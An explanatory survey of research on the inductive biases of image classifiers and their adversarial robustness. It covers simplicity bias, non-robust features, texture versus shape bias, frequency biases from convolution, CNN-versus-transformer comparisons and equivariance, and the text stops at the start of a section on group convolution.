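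To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label and leaves everything else intact. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result held for three kinds of architecture, for different optimizers and activation functions, and with 249 slab coordinates. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple coordinate was removed.

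Shah and colleagues built a second dataset from real images, with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, classifies the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

For networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent produces this behavior on a simplified dataset. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, at random, for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are noise. Each training step changes a neuron's weight on a coordinate in proportion to the average of

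label × coordinate

over the examples that activate the neuron. For the first coordinate this product is always 1, so every example pushes the weight the same way. For the second it is +1 for half the positive examples, −1 for the other half and 0 for the negative ones, so the pushes nearly cancel. With d coordinates, the weights on the first end up larger than those on the second by a factor of roughly √d, and the network makes almost no errors on new inputs.

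Relying on the simplest feature leaves the network with a small robustness margin. A classifier that averaged one rule per coordinate would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to alter a large share of the d coordinates, which takes an ℓ2 perturbation of order √d. To fool the trained network, the attacker only has to push one coordinate over its threshold, and the length of that step doesn't grow with d. Shah and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would fool a network on all inputs. For the 50-number data, 99.6% of it fell on the simple coordinate, and for the stacked images, 99.3% fell on the digit. Networks with different architectures had almost the same perturbation, which suggests that attacks transfer partly because the same feature is simplest for all of them.

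Simplicity bias can reduce clean accuracy too. In another version of the data, a tenth of the values in the simple coordinate carry no information about the label, so the best threshold is right 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates have seven slabs each and predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes with 180 optimizer settings each. The best networks scored 94% to 95% on new inputs and 98% to 99.9% on the training set. They had memorized most of the uninformative examples instead of learning any of the 49 perfect features.

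These datasets separate simple from complex features far more cleanly than photographs do, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings carry over. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later extended the theory in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), which defines the bias rigorously without relying on hand-built features and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even when the groups in a dataset are equally large and no feature is obviously misleading, because one group is harder for the model to learn than another.

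Researchers call a simple feature a shortcut when it predicts the label only in the setting where the training data came from. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. It tests for shortcuts by training a deliberately small network on the same data. If a network too limited to learn the real concept still scores well, the dataset probably contains something easier to learn.

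### What ensembles and adversarial training change

Engineers often average the outputs of several separately trained networks, called an ensemble, hoping that the networks' errors differ. Shah and colleagues found that this helps when many features are equally simple. On data with only five-slab coordinates, and too few examples to learn them well, each network scored about 75%, and the networks relied, by chance, on different coordinates. Ensembles of five raised accuracy by about 15 points and ensembles of ten by about 20. When the data also contained one simpler, noisier coordinate, every network relied on that one and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% for ensembles of three, five and ten.

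Adversarial training didn't overcome the preference for simple features in an experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each input had ten simpler coordinates, with five slabs and the two labels close together, and ten complex ones, with seven slabs and the labels farther apart. A classifier using all 20 coordinates could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 0.62, and one using only the simpler ones up to 0.30. When trained against perturbations of up to 0.25 or less, wide networks reached 100% robust accuracy, but shuffling showed that they combined several of the simpler coordinates and ignored all the complex ones. When the training limit was 0.30 or more, the networks needed the complex coordinates, but training failed and they did no better than chance, even at twice the width.

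On the stacked images, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%, with no loss of clean accuracy. It made the networks' use of the digit more robust, but they still ignored the photographs.

### Simplicity as a reason for good generalization

Simplicity bias is also one explanation of why large networks generalize even though many different rules fit their training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that neural network architecture favors simple functions by just the right amount.

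Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured its complexity K by how well a standard compression method shortened the string. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability that the network computed a given function fell exponentially with the function's complexity, roughly as 2⁻ᴷ.

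The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel:

2ᴷ functions × a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ each ≈ the same total for every K

A random network is therefore about as likely to compute something simple as something complex, whereas a function picked at random is almost certain to be complex. This balance is sensitive to how quickly the probability falls with complexity K. If it fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

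Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights of a tanh network from a wider distribution. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made far more errors. Its bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by even more. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs behaved similarly. The strongly biased ones predicted better, and their advantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels.

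Random sampling of weights also predicted fairly well which functions gradient descent would find. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the basic ability to generalize comes mostly from the architecture and the structure of the data, and the optimizer refines it.

Mingard and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues. A single threshold on the first of 50 coordinates is simple and classifies every ordinary input correctly, so the bias toward simplicity has worked by Mingard and colleagues' standard. Neither definition of simplicity includes how far inputs lie from the decision boundary, and the small margin matters only once someone deliberately moves an input. Mingard and colleagues also acknowledge, citing Shah and colleagues, that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find, but they could not make the bias in their own networks much stronger to see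 where the harm would begin.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Photographs don't come with labeled coordinates, so it is harder to say which features a network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature useful if

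average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input:

average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget > 0

A non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label on ordinary images but not under attack. Suppose y is the label, either +1 or −1, and f(x) is the feature's value. If y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every input, the average falls to −0.2, and the feature now tends to predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it.

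To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features could help a model. The experiment has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random, and in the other a fixed rule assigns the target, so that all cats might become deer.
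3. Perturb each image slightly until the classifier gives the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. People still see a cat, so the label "deer" looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images.

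The version with the fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from it only what people can see would call cats deer and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The network's correct answers have to come from the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also occur in real deer. With random targets, what people can see should be nearly useless, although the researcher Gabriel Goh found that a small amount of visible information leaks into the labels.

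Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. This keeps the features that the robust network uses and makes the others uninformative. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way was considerably harder to fool than one trained on the originals.

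A small example shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose an input has two numbers. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the first number is right 84.1% of the time. But an attacker can flip the more accurate classifier's answer on a typical input with a change of 0.125, while flipping the other's takes a change of about 1. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a general model of this kind and proved that adversarial training acts as if the second number were noisier than it is, which reduces its weight. They describe adversarial training as a prior, or inductive bias, toward features that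 match the attacker's measure of distance.

### Artifacts of a single network

The rival explanation is that some adversarial examples exploit irregularities in one network and reflect nothing about the data. Preetum Nakkiran supported it by constructing perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. Training a network on these altered images, labeled with the class each perturbation targets, does not teach it to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, which leaves room for other causes.

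Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation adds a pattern that belongs to another class, the copies should respond to it too, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar features. If it exploits an irregularity in the original network, the copies should hardly respond. Their score divides the change in the copies' outputs after the attack by the typical difference in outputs between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the outputs change about as much as they would if the class had changed, and a score near 0 means that they barely change.

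Crawford and colleagues ran a strong PGD attack on ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network was trained normally and another with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives robust accuracy and the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1.

| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Ordinary: scores below 0.1 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: scores below 0.1 |
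|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploited its own irregularities, while the strongest almost always used features that the copies shared. SAM removed many of the irregularities but left the features as easy to manipulate as before. The average perturbation needed to manipulate a feature was 0.013 with or without SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training.

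The two kinds of example also differ in how well they survive small changes. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored images that an ordinary PGD attack had altered, 95% kept the wrong label. Of the images altered to not transfer, 86% returned to the correct label. The researchers caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and the score is meaningful only where separately trained copies learn similar features.

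The shared features may depend on how networks learn as well as on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers were largely useless to networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Robust features remained useful. The non-robust patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit one style of training. This narrows the original claim but doesn't contradict the relabeling experiment's result, since both networks in that experiment learned from labels.

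The same work found that training on images with only robust features does not make a network fully robust, and suggested that adversarial vulnerability has other causes. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the gap at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy and ordinary training on the robust images gave 2.0%. Over 90% of the successful attacks on the second network also changed its copies' answers, so artifacts cannot explain most of the difference. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training rebuilds non-robust features even from images designed to exclude them. Features depend on how a network processes an image, which a dataset alone cannot determine.

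Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a different mechanism. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and many small changes can add up to a false signal. In toy models, reducing superposition made networks more robust, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis showed only that adversarial training reduced superposition. This result fits their explanation, but it would also appear if adversarial training reduced superposition and increased robustness independently.

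### Texture and shape

In photographs, texture is often the easy feature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks on images whose texture and shape came from different categories. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, producing pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test used 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 everyday categories. Four standard networks had classified all the source images correctly, so a wrong answer on a mixed image could not come from an inability to recognize the originals.

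Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on a category. The instructions said that there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, though those results are harder to interpret because such pictures look so unlike the training photographs.

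The preference for texture turned out to come largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the overall shapes but makes texture useless for predicting the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They also trained a version that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On the original photographs, this network's five best guesses included the right category 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. On the repainted images, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. Because small patches of texture are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs this way, ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to learn shapes.

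*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested recent image networks on small photographs in which shape and texture conflicted, and found that the standard networks still relied mainly on texture. Adding language guidance during training shifted them clearly toward shape.

### What a shape-bias score leaves out

Because the score ignores answers that match neither cue, two different networks can get the same result. A network that gives the shape category for 50 out of 100 images and the texture category for the other 50 scores 50%, and so does a network that gives each category 10 times and matches neither cue on the other 80. Many of the mixed images were hard for both people and networks to recognize. Researchers also combine the scores in different ways. For instance, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the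 median over categories, which can differ from a score that pools all the images.

The images are another source of error. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows cases in which style transfer copied outlines from the texture image along with its surface. A network that picks the "texture" category for the resulting image may be responding to shape. Some of the original textures were pictures of many whole objects, such as rows of bottles, which makes it likely that outlines were copied.

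*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that background texture affects scores on the original test, in which misleading texture covers the whole image. Removing that texture from the background does not change the object's shape, so a true measure of shape processing should hardly change. Instead, the scores of ordinary networks rose by about as much as training on repainted images had raised them on the original test. Part of the apparent gain from that training may therefore come from learning to ignore background texture rather than from better shape processing.

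### Shape bias and small perturbations

Geirhos and colleagues found that their shape-biased network was more robust to noise, changes in contrast and most other distortions, though not to blurring. None of these distortions were in its training data. Training on repainted and original images together reduced the error score on a standard set of 15 corruptions, such as snow, fog and compression, from 76.7 to 69.3. These results support the idea that an object's outline survives damage that destroys its texture.

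The digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues showed that robustness to corruptions is not evidence of robustness to attacks. The shape-bias score measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture are both strong and plainly visible to people, so it doesn't measure robustness to attacks either. The robustness margin depends on how much the network's response to its preferred cue changes when the pixels change slightly.

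In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, the networks relied completely on a handwritten 0 or 1, which has a distinct outline and almost no texture. After ordinary training, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 still fooled them on practically every image, but after adversarial training it almost never did, although they used the same digits both times. The networks may have recognized the digits by local strokes rather than overall form, so this is not a direct test of shape bias, but it shows that relying on a cue people find obvious is not enough to make a network robust.

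## Local image filters and the frequencies an attacker uses

A convolutional network builds two assumptions about images into its architecture. The first, locality, is that nearby pixels are related, so each neuron receives input from only a small patch. The second is that a detector useful in one part of an image is useful everywhere, so neurons at different positions use the same weights, called a filter or kernel. This is known as weight sharing. Together, these assumptions let a network learn from far fewer examples, but they also influence which patterns it learns and therefore which perturbations fool it.

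### What the two assumptions save

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, calculated the savings for an artificial task. Each image consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label says which. Everything else is noise. They compared three networks with k hidden neurons each. One of these, the locally connected network, uses small patches but separate weights for every position, so the effects of locality and weight sharing can be studied separately. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) makes the same comparison on a different task.

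| Network | Weights in the hidden layer | Order of training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least k²d |
| Locally connected | kd | at least kd, at most k(k + d) |
| Convolutional | d | at most k + d |

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, cut into patches of 4 by 4, has k = 64 patches of d = 48 values each. The fully connected network then has 196,608 weights, the locally connected network 3,072 and the convolutional network 48. The fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and learn the pattern separately in each one, and each of these requirements multiplies the data it needs by k. The locally connected network has the patches built in, and the convolutional network also learns one pattern from all of them. These bounds hold for gradient descent and other methods that treat all directions in the input space alike. An unrestricted training method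 could make a fully connected network imitate a convolutional one and save just as much data.

The benefit of weight sharing depends on the images. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analyzed networks that learn to imitate a convolutional "teacher" that applies one filter at P positions. If the positions are statistically independent, a locally connected network goes through the same stages of learning as a convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many steps. With D features at each position, a convolutional network needs a number of examples proportional to D if its filter is as wide as the teacher's, and about D log D if its filter is wider.

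Weight sharing can help less when neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. With noisy labels and equal step sizes, Mori and Weber's locally connected network ended up with lower error than their convolutional one. When they tuned each network's step size to the length of training, the locally connected network had lower error early on and the convolutional one later. Some benefits of convolution don't require shared weights. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) traces one of them, an implicit regularization that comes from the stability of gradient descent, to the small patches alone.

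### Frequencies within an image

In a photograph of a white picket fence under an evening sky, the sky darkens gradually from the horizon upward, a pattern of low spatial frequency. The fence alternates between light and dark every few pixels, so its spatial frequency is high. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of striped waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position. In an image 32 pixels wide, the longest horizontal wave completes one cycle across the image, while the shortest switches between light and dark at every pixel and completes 16. Removing the high frequencies from the photograph blurs the pickets into a pale band but hardly changes the sky.

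Researchers can apply the same transform to a perturbation and measure which frequencies an attack uses.

### The frequency bias of linear convolutional networks

The theory begins with networks that have convolutional layers but no activation functions. Such a network computes a weighted sum w · x, like any linear classifier, but gradient descent adjusts the separate layers instead of w itself, and this changes which classifier it finds. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows that, if the filters are as wide as the image and the network has L layers, training approaches a stationary point of

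minimize ‖ŵ‖₂⁄L subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ŵ is the Fourier transform of w, and the subscript 2/L specifies the norm. With two layers, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the frequency coefficients. In a fully connected linear network, training instead minimizes ‖w‖₂ at any depth.

The two linear classifiers that illustrated the choice of attack norm also illustrate this. Each has 100 inputs and ‖w‖₂ = 1. The classifier with a weight of 0.1 on every input contains a single frequency, uniform brightness, with a coefficient of 1. The classifier with a weight of 1 on a single input contains all 100 frequencies, with coefficients of size 0.1. If both fit the data equally well, a fully connected linear network favors neither. For a two-layer convolutional network, the norms are 1 and 10, so it favors the classifier with one frequency. With four layers,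 the norms are 1 and 1,000.

A preference for few frequencies protects against attacks that limit the change to each Fourier coefficient. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the two-layer network is as robust to these attacks as a linear classifier can be. When both example classifiers give a score of 1, the attacker must change each coefficient by more than 1 to fool the first, but by only a little over 0.1 to fool the second. If the limit applies to each pixel instead, the attacker must change each pixel by only a little over 0.1 to fool the first, but by more than 1 to fool the second.

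Practical networks use filters much smaller than the image. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) characterizes the inductive bias of two-layer linear networks with filters of any width. The bias depends on how many filters the network applies in parallel when images have several channels, such as red, green and blue, but not when they are grayscale.

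*The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives bounds showing that linear convolutional networks become less robust as their filters get larger and as the network gets deeper. Experiments on popular image datasets followed the same trends. A trend like this is to be expected for ℓ2 attacks, because minimizing ‖w‖₂ gives the widest margin and no other preference can give a wider one. In a two-layer network, a filter one pixel wide only rescales the image, so the preference for a small ‖w‖₂ remains, while a full-width filter replaces it with a preference for few frequencies.

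### Why small filters let in high frequencies

A preference for few frequencies could favor either high or low ones. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters shift the preference toward high frequencies. Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies.

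A filter that averages all 32 pixels in a row responds to uniform brightness and to no other frequency. A filter that averages three neighboring pixels is less selective. If the pixels alternate between +1 and −1, its output alternates between −1/3 and 1/3, which is a third the size of its response to a uniform brightness of 1. A one-pixel filter responds equally to every frequency.

For a filter w, a chosen interval of pixels and a chosen band of low frequencies, the principle takes the form

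(size of w outside the interval) + (size of ŵ outside the band) ≥ C‖w‖₂

where size means the ℓ2 norm and the constant C depends on the interval and the band. If the filter fits inside the interval, the first term is zero, and the high-frequency part must have a size of at least C‖w‖₂. In a linear network, the Fourier transforms of successive filters multiply, which Ortega Caro and colleagues use to extend the argument to several layers.

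The inequality guarantees only a minimum high-frequency response. It doesn't show that training will make a network rely on high frequencies, and the evidence for that is experimental. In *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) conclude from the same principle that local filters help a network generalize but somewhat reduce the range of functions it can express.

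### Experiments with filter size, depth and hidden signals

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, attacked them with PGD and computed the frequencies of the perturbations. Attacks on convolutional networks with small filters contained more high-frequency energy than attacks on those with full-width filters. When the researchers increased the filter size from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32 pixels on grayscale images, the high-frequency share of the networks' weights fell, and the differences were larger with three hidden layers than with one. Locally connected networks, which have equally small patches but don't share weights, used high frequencies much less, so the effect requires weight sharing as well as small patches.

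A second experiment tested which frequencies a network can easily learn. The researchers added a faint noise pattern to every training and test image, using only low, medium or high frequencies. All images in a class had the same pattern, so a network that learned it could identify the class from the pattern alone. Linear networks classify at most about 41% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the added patterns, linear networks with three hidden layers had the following accuracy.

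| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

With only one hidden layer, the small-filter network scored 50.0% on medium frequencies and 53.6% on high frequencies, so most of its advantage appeared with more layers.

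The bias matters only if the data contain useful high frequencies. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared five datasets in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, the journal version of the work. Networks with small shared filters used higher frequencies on two sets of small photographs and on photographs of house numbers. The same pattern did not appear on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, which have little useful fine detail.

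The frequency content of a network's weights is also only loosely related to that of the attacks on it, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50 in the 2020 experiments. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs to disturb only some of the features a network has learned.

### Other architectures fail at other frequencies

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, in proportions that depend on their contents. This mechanism, called attention, lets distant parts of an image interact from the first layer onward. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels a side on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 trained only until it reached a similar accuracy, about 80%. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had lower frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet,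 especially when the patches were large. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, much like a convolution, and giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further.

Caro and colleagues found the same ordering in networks trained on ImageNet. Attacks on purely convolutional networks had the highest frequencies, and attacks on vision transformers had the lowest. Hybrids of the two fell in between, as did MLP-style networks, which use neither convolution nor attention to combine patches.

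But PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fooled the transformers almost as often as ResNet-18, succeeding on at least 99.7% of test images for every transformer and 100% for ResNet-18. In the abstract of the 2020 version, Ortega Caro and colleagues write that larger filters or no convolutions reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". They omit this qualification from the abstract of the journal version. Because almost every attack succeeded, the experiment shows that nearly all the margins are smaller than 8/255, but not whether some of the networks have slightly wider margins than others.

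Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar result with a different method. They attacked images, blurred them by removing all frequencies above a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40% as useful detail returned, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies of the perturbation did too. For transformers, the decline began at lower frequencies, and even with strong blurring they did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked images than on clean ones. Without blurring, both kinds of network got every attacked image wrong.

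Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. But their attacks targeted networks without a filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter could put the perturbation into the low frequencies.

A theorem gives another reason not to expect convolution itself to protect a network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training. For a typical input x with n numbers, a single gradient step with a length of order ‖x‖/√n changes the answer with high probability. For a 32 by 32 pixel color image, that is roughly 2% of ‖x‖, times a constant that depends on the network. The smallest perturbation that changes a random linear classifier's answer is about as long, because its score w · x is typically about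 ‖x‖‖w‖/√n, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives a margin of about ‖x‖/√n. The theorem's proof requires smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. It doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

### Spectral bias

A preference for certain frequencies in images is easy to confuse with spectral bias, which *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023) describes as the tendency of networks to learn the target function's frequencies from low to high. In spectral bias, frequency means how rapidly the function's output varies as the whole input changes, whereas spatial frequency means how rapidly brightness varies across one image.

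A linear classifier whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard responds only to the finest detail in an image. Yet its score changes at a constant rate as that detail gets stronger, so the function varies slowly. Another classifier might round the average brightness of an image to a whole number from 0 to 255 and answer "yes" if the number is even. It uses only the lowest spatial frequency, but its answer flips every time the rounded brightness rises by one level.

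Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at different stages of training. Early on, the perturbations were relatively large and had low spatial frequencies. Later they became smaller and shifted to higher frequencies. The researchers interpret this as a sign of spectral bias, although they measured only the frequencies within the perturbations.

Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, tested whether a training algorithm with less spectral bias gives more robust networks. They split the target function into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part that contribute equally to its variance, and compare the errors the network makes on each:

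spectral bias = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low)

If the high-frequency error is 0.09 and the low-frequency error is 0.01, the spectral bias is 0.8. A value of zero means the network has learned both parts equally well.

They trained networks with the same layout in two ways. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, while adaptive random Fourier features chooses the input weights by random sampling and then solves for the output weights directly. On a rapidly varying function of one variable, the spectral bias stayed close to 1 with gradient descent and came close to 0 with adaptive random Fourier features.

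The researchers then used both methods to train handwritten-digit classifiers to equal accuracy and added random noise to the test images. With noise on 50 of the 784 pixels, the Fourier-feature networks kept more of their accuracy. With noise on every pixel, the networks trained by gradient descent did better, unless the researchers also used noisy images to decide when to stop training the Fourier-feature networks. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

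Kammonen and colleagues call the noise an adversarial attack, but they did not choose it to fool a particular network. They also measured spectral bias on the one-variable function but not on the digit classifiers. The test therefore does not show whether lower spectral bias improves robust accuracy.

### Convolutional networks and transformers compared fairly

Early reports that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks often compared large, extensively pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures. Later comparisons matched the networks' size and training, for instance by pairing ResNet-50 with the transformer DeiT-S. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarizes the results. In 2021, Bai and colleagues found that transformers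 are not inherently more robust under the same training, and in 2022 Mo and colleagues found that they don't necessarily do better under attack after standard training. In 2024, Dingeto and Kim made transformers more robust than convolutional networks with a new regularization method, but that advantage comes from the added regularization.

Transformers have an advantage on difficult natural images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, they scored 28.1%, against 6.5% for comparable convolutional networks. The 2026 review attributes this largely to a greater reliance on shape. It also reports that transformers lose accuracy faster than ResNets when an attacker shifts the positions of the striped waves that make up an image. Combining the two kinds of network can help against attackers who cannot see their weights, because one perturbation is unlikely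 to fool both.

The broadest recent comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 40 pretrained networks. The researchers adapted each one to six small image datasets using adversarial training, tuning the training settings separately for each combination. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common distortions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

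When training updated all the weights for 50 passes through the data, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. ConvNeXt did best overall, with an average accuracy of about 66% across all datasets and tests. Two versions of CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, came next with about 63%. Among networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, hybrids did better than purely convolutional networks.

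The ranking depends partly on the training objective. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Transformers did about as well with TRADES as with classic adversarial training. The largest networks compared had 90 million parameters, and the researchers note that transformers may do better at larger scales.

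## Built-in symmetry: invariance and equivariance

Weight sharing builds a symmetry into a convolutional network, so when an object moves across an image, the pattern of responses in the network's layers moves with it. Designers can build in other symmetries, such as rotation, in much the same way. These symmetries make a network respond consistently to transformed copies of an input, but they don't limit how much its output can change when an attacker alters individual pixels, and in some cases they make that attack easier.

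### Two kinds of consistency

Let T stand for a transformation of the input, such as a quarter turn. A function f is invariant to a set of transformations if, for every input x and every T in the set,

f(Tx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

where T′ is a matching transformation of the output. A program that counts the cells on a microscope slide should be invariant to rotation. A program that draws an outline around each cell should be equivariant, because the outlines should turn with the slide. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing.

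*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) requires the transformations to form a group, meaning that combining any two gives another in the group and each can be undone. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The paper recommends equivariant inner layers even when the network's final answer should be invariant. If an early layer recorded only that two eyes and a mouth appear somewhere, at some angle, later layers could not tell a face from a scrambled one.

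### Group convolution

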